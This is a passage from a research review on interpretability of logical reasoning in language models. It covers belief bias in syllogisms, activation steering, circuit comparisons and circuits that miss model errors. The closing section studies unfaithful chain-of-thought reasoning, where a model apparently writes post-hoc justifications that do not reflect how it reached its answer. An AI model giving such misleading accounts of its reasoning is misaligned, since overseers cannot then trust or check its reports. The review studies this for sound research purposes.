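People in the 1983 experiment erred mostly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When answering directly, seven of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested instead erred more often by rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 71% of these valid arguments but accepted only 19% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

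The answer key follows traditional logic in assuming that every category has members, but the prompts don't mention this. The unstated assumption could explain a few of these rejections, but it can't be the main reason for them, because Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion.

Writing out a chain of thought reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models, from 0.348 to 0.095 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.017 in Qwen3-14B. It made no difference to Qwen3-32B, whose content effect was already low at 0.063. A chain of thought can also lend support to a believable but wrong answer. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model output that classified an argument for "No birds are cows" as a classic valid deduction, although the argument's premises did not support that conclusion.

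### Two directions that overlap

To look for the source of the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues gave each model two tasks. One was to judge whether an argument is valid, and the other was to judge whether a single statement, such as "All evergreens are pines", is true. In each task they saved the residual stream at the last token before the answer, then subtracted the average vector for one answer from the average for the other:

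$$v = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}, \qquad p = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $v$ is the validity direction and $p$ is the plausibility direction. Each average covers the vectors for which the model gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

Next, they tested whether these directions control the answers. They added $v$ when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every answer when done in late layers but had little effect in early ones. The same was true of $p$ for judgements of truth.

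They then measured how closely the two directions align, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, p) = \frac{v \cdot p}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

Perpendicular directions have a similarity of 0. In the two models that the paper examines most closely, the average similarity over the layers where steering worked well was between about 0.5 and 0.64. For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues also made directions for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is broader than another. These directions had a similarity to $v$ of between −0.17 and 0.13.

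These comparisons don't rule out the simpler explanation that the overlap partly reflects a general tendency to say yes. "Valid" and "true" both endorse what the prompt says, and the vectors come from just before the answer. A better control would be a true-or-false task unrelated to beliefs about the world, such as judging whether a word contains the letter "e".

Grouping by the model's own answers also creates some overlap. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, about two-thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid would have believable conclusions, compared with one-third of those it called invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's would then also capture some of the difference in believability. This can't explain all of the overlap, which was about as large with chain of thought, when the groups were much better balanced. Using equal numbers of believable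 and unbelievable conclusions in each group would remove this source of overlap.

### What steering across tasks shows

Steering a model with the plausibility direction can also change its judgements of validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that nine of the ten models had at least one layer where steering with one task's direction reversed more than 75% of answers on the other task.

This shows that moving along $p$ can change a verdict, but it adds little to the earlier results. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding one also adds 60% of the other. Since $v$ controls the verdict, any vector that overlaps with it enough should also change the verdict. The experiment doesn't show that a believable conclusion normally moves the model a comparable distance along $p$.

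Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the content effect tended to be larger when overlap was greater, across 57 combinations of model and prompt. An increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity predicted an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). At the same similarity, the predicted content effect was 0.19 higher when models answered directly than when they used a chain of thought.

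### A debiasing test

If the model confuses validity with truth, pushing its internal state towards the one it usually has when judging validity might help. To test this, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for all the validity questions, subtracted the average for all the truth questions, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's internal vectors while it judged validity.

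In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made almost as many errors, but they no longer depended much on believability. In Qwen3-14B the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% may be a mistake, because the paper's main table gives the same accuracy for this model with chain of thought and no steering.

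Bertolazzi and colleagues take the success of this method as further evidence for their explanation. But the two tasks also differ in their instructions, their length and whether they include premises, and the added vector reflects all of these differences. Adding it doesn't specifically remove the overlap between $v$ and $p$, so the test can't show that removing the overlap reduced the bias.

### Steering that depends on the argument

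In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) set out to reduce the bias without first explaining it. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and trained probes on the models' internal vectors. Validity and plausibility were both easiest to detect about two-thirds of the way through the layers, so the team intervened there.

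Their steering vector is the average internal vector when the model is right minus the average when it is wrong. They multiplied it by a fixed number between −3 and 3 and added it at the last token of the prompt. They seem to have chosen the best multiplier on the same arguments they used to report results, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

| Model and method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Content effect before | Content effect after |
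|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fixed steering | 58.2 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed steering | 78.3 | 85.1 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed steering | 85.0 | 83.3 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed steering | 88.9 | 89.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed steering | 77.8 | 77.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, K-CAST | 77.8 | 92.6 | 17.5 | 4.0 |

These content effects are in percentage points and are not comparable with Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures. They also include gaps in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a model that called every argument valid would have a content effect of 50 instead of 0.

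Fixed steering did not help Llama 3.2 3B at any strength. A negative multiplier made the model more accurate on valid arguments but less accurate on invalid ones, and a positive multiplier did the reverse. Valentino and colleagues therefore developed *K-CAST*, which chooses the sign separately for each argument. It compares the model's internal vector for the argument with stored vectors from training arguments whose validity is known. If most of the closest stored vectors came from valid arguments, K-CAST steers the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid".

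K-CAST raised the model's accuracy by almost 15 points. CAST, a simpler version that compares the vector with an average for valid arguments and an average for invalid ones, raised it by about 3 points. For Qwen2.5 3B, neither version changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points, though both reduced the content effect.

K-CAST is in effect a classifier that overrides the model's answer. Its success suggests that the internal vectors often contain information about validity that the answer doesn't reflect, but it doesn't show that steering repaired the model's reasoning. Comparing K-CAST's accuracy with that of its nearest-neighbour vote alone could show whether steering adds anything.

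Valentino and colleagues checked three of the models for side effects of fixed steering. *Perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased by 2–4% in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, but by 9–12% in Gemma 2 9B, depending on the language. The team also tried two other reasoning tests.

| Model | ProntoQA before (%) | ProntoQA after (%) | Rulebreakers before (%) | Rulebreakers after (%) |
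|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 | 53.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 | 52.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

ProntoQA tests deduction from several premises. Rulebreakers includes inferences that are formally valid but factually unacceptable, so a model needs its knowledge of the world to do well. Steering a model to ignore content is therefore likely to lower its performance on Rulebreakers somewhat. These checks didn't include K-CAST, so its side effects are unknown.

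A system can also avoid the bias if the language model doesn't make the final judgement of validity. SemEval, a series of research competitions, ran a 2026 contest on judging whether syllogisms are valid regardless of their content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) entered a system that extracts each argument's form, partly with a language model, and looks it up in a table of 24 valid forms. The system got a perfect score on the main English task, but this doesn't explain why models are biased when they judge validity themselves.

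### Does the overlap cause the bias?

Believable content may sway a model's judgement because the model's internal directions for "true" and "valid" overlap. A believable conclusion would move the model's internal vector towards "true", and so also towards "valid", making the model more likely to accept the argument. Specific attention heads could supply the information about belief. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that heads carrying belief biases can interfere with their syllogism circuit.

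The overlap and the bias could also both come from the training text. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so models see few valid arguments with false conclusions. The text might produce the overlap, which then causes the bias, or it might produce the two separately. For example, a model could learn to rely on believability when it can't work out the logic. That would fit Lampinen and colleagues' finding that belief matters less on easy problems.

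The chain-of-thought results show that the overlap alone is not enough to produce a large bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues found much less bias with chain of thought than with direct answers, but no significant difference in overlap. The verdict may already have been settled in the written reasoning, which would leave little room for belief to affect the final answer.

Changing the training text would test Bertolazzi and colleagues' suggestion, but it wouldn't separate the two explanations, because both predict that the overlap and the bias would shrink together. To separate them, researchers would also have to change the overlap while keeping the text the same. For example, they could train copies of a model on the same text and penalise only one copy for overlap between its validity and plausibility directions.

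| Training text | Penalty on overlap | If the overlap causes the bias | If the text produces each separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments mostly have true conclusions | No | Large bias | Large bias |
| Valid arguments mostly have true conclusions | Yes | Small bias | Large bias |
| Truth and validity are unrelated | No | Small bias | Small bias |

The explanations differ only in the middle row. The penalised model would still have to judge the truth of single statements as well as before. Otherwise, the penalty might have reduced the bias by damaging the model's knowledge. Erasing the validity direction from an existing model wouldn't work, because in late layers that direction encodes the model's verdict, whatever caused that verdict.

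Lampinen and colleagues also ask whether models copy people's biased reasoning or develop the bias because most of their training text is believable. Training a model on believable text that contains only correct reasoning would help answer this. If the bias still appeared, human reasoning errors in the text would not be necessary to produce it.

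## How well do circuits account for errors and contradictions?

When a model contradicts itself on two equivalent questions, it may have processed them with different circuits, or with one circuit that carried different values each time. Comparing the circuits for differently worded prompts can help distinguish these cases. The PropLogic-MI experiments analysed only correct answers, so they could not show whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model it came from.

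### Comparing circuits across equivalent prompts

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives a way to measure how similar two circuits are. It starts from a *soft circuit*, which scores every connection between a model's components instead of sorting connections into those inside the circuit and those outside it. The score of a connection $e$ is the average effect of ablating it:

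$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without that connection, and $L$ scores the output for prompt $x$ against the expected answer $y$. Sun estimates these effects for all connections at once because removing them one at a time would take too long.

Two kinds of prompt, $s$ and $s'$, have *equivalent* circuits at level $\alpha$ if their soft circuits rank the connections in a similar enough order:

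$$\rho(c_s, c_{s'}) \ge \alpha$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. *Circuit stability* extends this to a whole task. Sun divides the task into subtasks, for example by prompt length, and averages $\rho$ over randomly drawn pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, Sun uses the lowest average. A model is stable at level $\varepsilon$ if that average exceeds $\varepsilon$.

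The definitions don't specify how high $\alpha$ should be, and the choice affects the results. Sun divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, and compared the circuits of Google's Gemma-2-2B on them. At $\alpha = 0.4$, all 64 subtasks belonged to one group. At 0.6, there were about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were separate from problems with a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers reformulates a problem without changing its answer, but the model was not consistent under this change. For some combinations of lengths, its accuracy changed by more than 20%.

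In Sun's other main case, Microsoft's 1.3-billion-parameter model phi-1.5 evaluated expressions built from "True", "False" and logical operators. If "not" is the only operator, adding parentheses never changes the value, so "not not True" and "not (not True)" should get the same answer. A statistical test showed that phi-1.5 used different soft circuits for the two kinds of expression. Its performance fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses, and he reports that adding them to any such expression made the model flip its prediction. Flipping every answer to a true-or-false question turns an accuracy of $p$ into $1 - p$, so if the 40% is in percentage points, accuracy must have fallen from about 70% to about 30%.

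The change of circuit accompanied contradictions in this case, but phi-1.5 also used different circuits when the expressions contained "and" or "or", and its answers there were much more consistent. Sun considers the difference appropriate in those two cases, because parentheses can then change the value. (The paper's example, "not False and True", doesn't show this because it is true under either grouping, but "not False and False" does.) The change of circuit may partly reflect the processing of parentheses, which even a model that evaluates the expression perfectly has to do.

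Sun also found that chain-of-thought prompting raised both accuracy and circuit stability on sports questions in two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Sun divided the questions at random, so the result shows that the circuit varied less between samples, but not that equivalent questions shared a circuit.

### One judgement in two formats

A model can also contradict itself when the question stays the same and only the form of the answer changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied this in models used as judges, which grade texts written by people or other models. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This is a mild contradiction, because 3 is the middle of the scale.

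The team traced circuits in five open models on five judging tasks, with answers given once as a rating from 1 to 5 and once as a label such as "Yes" or "No". They call the part shared by both circuits the *latent evaluator* and the parts specific to one format the *task formatters*. They argue that the contradictions arise because the latent evaluator forms a stable judgement, but the formatters in the last layers convert it unreliably into an answer.

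To test this, they saved the latent evaluator's values from a prompt that the model rated highly and inserted them into a prompt with labels that the model would otherwise have answered negatively. If these components carry the judgement, the answer should become positive. The table shows how often this happened on the three tasks with the most usable prompt pairs.

| Model (all figures in %) | Does one sentence follow from another? | Are two sentences similar? | Is a review positive? |
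|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 | not reported | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.0 | 5.1 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7 | 96.8 | 1.1 |

The transfer worked well in Qwen2.5-7B but usually failed in most other cases. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. On the first task, a formatter in Gemma-3-27B spread its support over three labels ("entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction"), so no single label won. Yet Qwen2.5-7B nearly always switched its answer with the same three labels. They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the latent evaluator's values depend on the format, but reply that adding a single direction at the same components does change the answer in these models. This makes their account plausible, but only Qwen2.5-7B provides strong support for it across tasks.

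The first column covers the task closest to logic in this study. It uses MultiNLI, a well-known set of sentence pairs for which people judged whether one sentence follows from the other in the everyday sense, which depends on knowledge of the world as well as logical form.

### How much rewording changes a circuit

A comparison of circuits needs a baseline, just as a flip rate does, because two circuits traced from different examples of the same task will differ somewhat by chance. Feldhus and colleagues measured this variation by splitting their examples in half at random, tracing a circuit from each half and calculating the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. They treat the result as the most overlap one can expect after rewording.

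They then reworded the prompts in two ways. The milder version changed the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to a request to rate its acceptability. The stronger version also renamed labels, changing "Premise" to "Statement A", for instance. The table compares circuits made from the 100 highest-ranked connections.

| Model and task (Jaccard index, %) | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
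|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |
| **Average** | **64.9** | **61.7** | **42.1** |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as changing the examples does. This is true on average, but individual rows vary widely. The ceiling is not strict, since two of the six reworded circuits exceeded it. Each half has fewer examples than the full set, and the examples differ between halves, whereas the reworded prompts ask about the same sentences as the originals.

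Renaming the labels had a larger effect, reducing the average overlap to 42%. Circuits for different judging tasks overlapped by 24–49%, so by this measure, changing the labels can alter a circuit about as much as changing the task.

These figures describe whole tasks, so they can't show whether the circuits differ more on the items where a model's answer changes. Testing this would require tracing circuits separately for pairs where the model contradicts itself and pairs where it doesn't, with the same number of examples in each group.

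### Different circuits can give the same answer

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a task may not have a single circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PropLogic-MI, searched GPT-2 for several circuits that perform the same task. They required each circuit to work by itself, with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they penalised the search for reusing its connections.

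Their main task was *indirect object identification*, a common test case in interpretability research. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", a model should continue with "Sara". Chen and colleagues found two circuits that each did this with 100% accuracy. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. They call this close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is about twice the roughly 46 connections that two random selections of those sizes would share.

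Other methods of finding circuits had the same problem. One method examines attention heads in an arbitrary order, and it found a different circuit when the order changed. Another found different circuits when the prompts contained different names.

This can happen because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so many different selections of components can have nearly the same total. Suppose that three components contribute +2, +2 and −2 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The full model's lead is +2, and the first component alone gives the same lead, as does the second. These two circuits share no components, but both match the full model's lead exactly. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this argument under certain assumptions about how contributions combine.

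When the team ran the search 20 times with the penalty, 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in any of the circuits appeared in all of them. Random circuits of the same size would almost never share a single connection across all 20 runs, yet the paper presents this result as evidence against a common core. The 11 connections also performed the task with over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of them reached 86.7%.

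The three connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head in layer 10, and then to the output. That head belongs to a group that normally lowers the logits of the names it reads. With so few connections, the circuit may just lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name appears in the prompt. This would favour "Sara", since "Courtney" appears twice. If so, the circuit resembles the one that Kim and colleagues found for syllogisms, which cancels a repeated letter, and its method would fail when the right answer was the repeated name.

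Even these connections are not individually necessary, since removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or above. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. This is puzzling because removing one link already breaks the chain, and the paper does not explain in detail why removing a second does so much more damage.

### Different answers can come from shared components

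A circuit specifies which components matter, but the answer also depends on the values they carry, so finding that two questions share a circuit doesn't rule out contradictory answers. In the patching example from PropLogic-MI, one prompt states that B is False and the other that B is True. A model could use the same components for both and correctly give opposite answers. It could also use the same components for a question and its contrapositive but get only one of them right because one of the values was slightly too small.

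Overlap between circuits may also have little to do with the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks in five models. They asked whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, which they call consistency, and whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does, which they call specificity. Their "consistency" concerns the parts a model uses, not whether its answers agree.

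The researchers built two kinds of circuits, one made of whole attention heads and MLP layers and the other of individual neurons, and used two methods to find each kind. For each example, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the examples.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 78–89% | 4–5% |
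| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 1–5 points | 27–29 points |

Each range covers both methods. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but very few of the neurons recur. Circuits made of whole components recur reliably but are hardly task-specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers, so much of the overlap probably comes from parts that the model needs for any text.

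The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. If one team studies a question with the first method and another team studies a reformulation of it with the second, their circuits will look different whether or not the model handles both wordings the same way.

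Evaluating Boolean expressions, one of the six tasks, produced some of the weakest results. The same components recurred across examples, but removing them harmed performance little more than removing a random set of the same size and type. Regular reuse of a component on logic questions is therefore poor evidence that it performs the logical computation.

Feldhus and colleagues found somewhat better specificity for their latent evaluator. In four of their five models, removing it usually harmed performance on knowledge tests less than removing a random set did. Removing it from Qwen2.5-7B still reduced accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, compared with 20% after removing a random set.

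### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

The arithmetic that allows several circuits for one task can also explain why a circuit doesn't reproduce the model's mistakes. Suppose the third component in the example above contributes −5 on a harder prompt, while the other two still contribute +2 each. The full model's lead is now −1, so it gives the wrong answer, but either single-component circuit still gives the right one. Testing those circuits only on easy prompts would not reveal this mismatch.

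Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether this happens with published circuits and methods. They compare the circuit's choice $\hat y_C(x)$ with the model's choice $\hat y_M(x)$ and ignore whether the circuit is right. *Correct agreement* is how often the two match on prompts that the model answers correctly, and *error agreement* is how often they match on prompts that it gets wrong:

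$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \ne y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer. When the model makes an error, the circuit reproduces it only if it gives the same wrong answer.

Their main test used GPT-2 Small on the two-name task, where the model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The team evaluated a circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and circuits from three automated methods. The table shows the results under mean ablation.

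| Circuit (all figures in %) | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Correct agreement, matched by margin | Error agreement, matched by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 11.3 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.0 | 11.1 |

The circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. That is worse than chance, since picking one of the two names at random would match 50% of the errors. When a circuit failed to match an error, it gave the right answer. The circuit found by hand, for example, correctly answered about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong.

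Ordinary measures of circuit faithfulness don't reveal this. The circuit found by hand reproduced 95.6% of the model's behaviour by the usual score, which compares average logit differences. Counting matching answers over all prompts would not have revealed it either, because the model is so rarely wrong. The circuit matched the model on about 98.8% of prompts, but a "circuit" that always gave the right name would have matched on 99.1%.

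All three automated methods were designed to match the model's full set of output probabilities, even on prompts the model got wrong, so a focus on correct answers does not explain their failure. But errors made up only about 1% of the prompts used to find the circuits, which means a method could match the model closely on average while missing most of the errors.

Chen and colleagues' alternative circuits have not been tested on whether they reproduce the full model's errors. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, and the full model scored 100% on their prompts, so there were no errors to reproduce. Circuits that agree on every easy prompt might disagree on hard ones, so requiring them to match the model's errors could rule some of them out.

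### Where the gap narrows

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap in several settings, for different reasons.

One reason is the ablation method. If the parts outside the circuit take their values from another prompt with three different names, instead of from an average, the hand-made circuit's error agreement rises from 15.2% to 40.6%, but its correct agreement falls to 91.2%. The highest error agreement on this task was 51.4%, for a circuit with 6,498 connections.

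A second task used a small model that predicts the next argument in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 names. The model was wrong on 35% of prompts. A hand-made circuit matched the model's correct answers more often than its errors, but this gap shrank from 41 points to 8 when the team changed the ablation. This was mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%, while agreement on errors rose only slightly. One automated circuit had no such gap to begin with. It matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers, which shows that a circuit can reproduce errors about as often as correct answers, though this one did not reproduce either very well.

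The most important reason is that errors are often near ties. If a model only slightly prefers the wrong answer, a small disturbance will change its choice, and replacing most of its connections is a large one. Its correct answers tend to have a larger *margin* (the lead of the top answer over the next), so they change less often. The circuit could therefore agree with the full model less often on errors even if it represented errors and successes equally well.

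To control for this, the team paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. On multiple-choice science questions, this often removed much of the gap. For one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, agreement was 80.0% across all correct answers but only 46.7% across the matched ones, which was lower than the 54.9% agreement on errors. This circuit was bad at reproducing close decisions, whether or not the model's answer was correct. Some gaps remained, including gaps of 15–21 points for medium-sized circuits in Gemma-2-2B on the easier questions.

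Matching made less difference on the task with two names (last two columns of the table). All 12 combinations of circuit and ablation still had a gap of 22 to 88 points. Close decisions therefore explain only a small part of the result for most of these circuits, which score the right name higher even when the model scores the wrong one slightly higher. For subtraction, the team could match only 20 of 56 errors, too few to tell how much close decisions explain.

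The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well than correct answers. In one set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, but a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. Giving errors more weight on the names task raised one method's agreement with the model's errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but reduced its agreement with correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over 100,000 prompts, that change would reproduce about 245 more errors and roughly 7,600 fewer correct answers.

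A simple adjustment can also inflate error agreement. When the model errs on the names task, it always chooses the repeated name, so adding a constant to that name's logit makes any circuit reproduce more of the model's errors. In some of the team's tests, this worked at least as well as more complex remedies, but it does not explain why the model fails on one prompt and succeeds on another.

### Restoring the missing errors

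Zhang and colleagues then looked for parts that the hand-made circuit lacked. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one kind of position in the prompt, and kept those that helped the circuit reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. The final circuit had the original 26 heads and 63 of these additions.

They tested it on 26,000 prompts that they had kept apart from the search, of which the model got 225 wrong.

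| Circuit (all figures in %) | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit | 99.34 | 14.2 |
| With a constant added in favour of the repeated name | 98.93 | 20.4 |
| With random additions of the same kind (range) | not reported | 17.3–41.3 |
| With the 63 selected additions | 98.93 | 75.1 |

The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 correct answers. Neither its larger size nor a general lean towards the repeated name can explain an improvement that large. The loss of correct answers may be somewhat greater than it appears here, because correct agreement fell by 0.85 points on another fresh sample, twice as much as in the main test. The extended circuit is also much harder to understand, because it has 89 parts instead of 26.

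The team traced how the additions produce the wrong answers. In the original account of this circuit, *name mover heads* copy a name to the output, and *inhibition heads* steer them away from the name that appears twice. The additions interfere with this process in two ways.

The first involves the object in the sentence, such as "bone". Some of the restored heads carry information about it to the inhibition heads, which then steer the name movers towards the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues inserted only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the object information with that from a prompt that used "snack" corrected the extended circuit on 107 of the 137. When they held the inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

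The second involves the correct name. Five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents it, making the name harder for the name movers to retrieve. Inserting this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the 137 errors occur with either change alone.

This is an unusually detailed explanation of wrong answers, but it covers only the errors that the additions recovered, not all 225. It also doesn't show why a word like "bone" causes the trouble.

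Some errors may simply reflect a response bias toward certain answer letters, which Qwen2.5-0.5B seems to show on science questions. Adding a fixed adjustment for each letter to a circuit's output raised its error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and its correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit had apparently lost this bias, which is similar to the tendency to say Yes.

### Three tests for an explanation of a failure

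Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers report correct agreement and error agreement separately, for circuits of several sizes, along with the number of errors and the ablation method. They consider error agreement necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Their study and the other results together suggest three tests for any claim about why a model fails.

A proposed mechanism should reproduce the model's exact wrong answer more often than guessing or a general bias would, on close decisions as well as clear ones. For a contradiction, it should also reproduce the right answer to the other question. Suppose a circuit for the rain questions had the hand-made circuit's rates of agreement with the model, 99.5% on the original question and 15.2% on the contrapositive, and that matches on the two questions were independent. When the model answered the original correctly and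 the contrapositive wrongly, the circuit would reproduce both answers only 15% of the time. In about 84% of cases, it would answer both correctly and so fail to reproduce the contradiction.

An explanation fitted to known mistakes should also identify others. The extended circuit partly does this, since it reproduced errors on prompts not used in the search, but someone still has to run it on each prompt to see what it does. A stronger prediction would describe in advance which prompts will fail. For example, if the object in the sentence causes many errors, researchers should be able to use a good explanation to predict which other objects will cause them, then test that prediction against the full model's answers. Sun's result on addition is closer to this, because a difference between circuits led him to expect accuracy to differ when the numbers are swapped. Someone using the same reasoning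 without already knowing what the parentheses meant would have predicted contradictions for phi-1.5 on all three kinds of Boolean expression.

Changing the proposed mechanism should correct the errors it explains and leave other answers alone, and should do this better than an equally large change elsewhere. Restricting late attention, the proposed remedy for the negation shortcut, corrected a minority of errors on negated prompts with little harm to performance on positive ones. A repair by itself is weak evidence. For example, adding a constant in favour of the name that appears only once would correct many of GPT-2's errors without identifying their cause. A repair is more convincing if the explanation also predicts which errors the repair will not fix.

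None of the circuits for logical tasks described here has passed all three tests. Zhang and colleagues tested names, code documentation, science questions and subtraction, and Chen and colleagues studied names, documentation and grammar. The only evidence on logical tasks comes from Sun's experiment on Boolean expressions, Li and Subramani's Boolean task and, as a borderline case, Feldhus and colleagues' entailment judgements. None of these three studies measured error agreement.

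Applying the tests to logic would require an open model that often contradicts itself on equivalent questions. Researchers could find a circuit using half of the question families and test whether it reproduces both the right and the wrong answers in the other half. They would need many contradictions to measure this precisely. With 225 errors, as in the test of the extended circuit, a measured agreement of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but with 20 errors the margin is about 19.

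## Does a model's written reasoning show why it contradicts itself?

A chain of thought seems to be the simplest form of interpretability because it is in plain English and anyone can read it, even when a commercial model's internals are closed to outsiders. It is also part of the computation, since the model takes its earlier words as input when it generates the next one. If a model contradicts itself on the two versions of the rain question, comparing its two written arguments might reveal the mistake.

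A model's written reasoning can show why it contradicts itself only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that the written steps produced the answer. A model might instead settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it, which researchers call *post-hoc rationalization*. Faithful reasoning can still be incorrect, as when a model adds two numbers wrongly and writes down the wrong sum it computed. Even a valid proof of a correct answer is unfaithful if the model recalled the answer and then invented the proof.

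### Two arguments for the same answer

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered No when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its written reasoning was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered No when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, on the grounds that places on different continents have no meaningful north–south relation. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

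Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such cases in 4,834 pairs of questions about locations, dates, lengths and areas. The questions in a pair differ only in the order of the two things compared, so one answer should be Yes and the other No. Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

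1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points from an even split.
3. The question it did worse on was one where this lean favoured the wrong answer.

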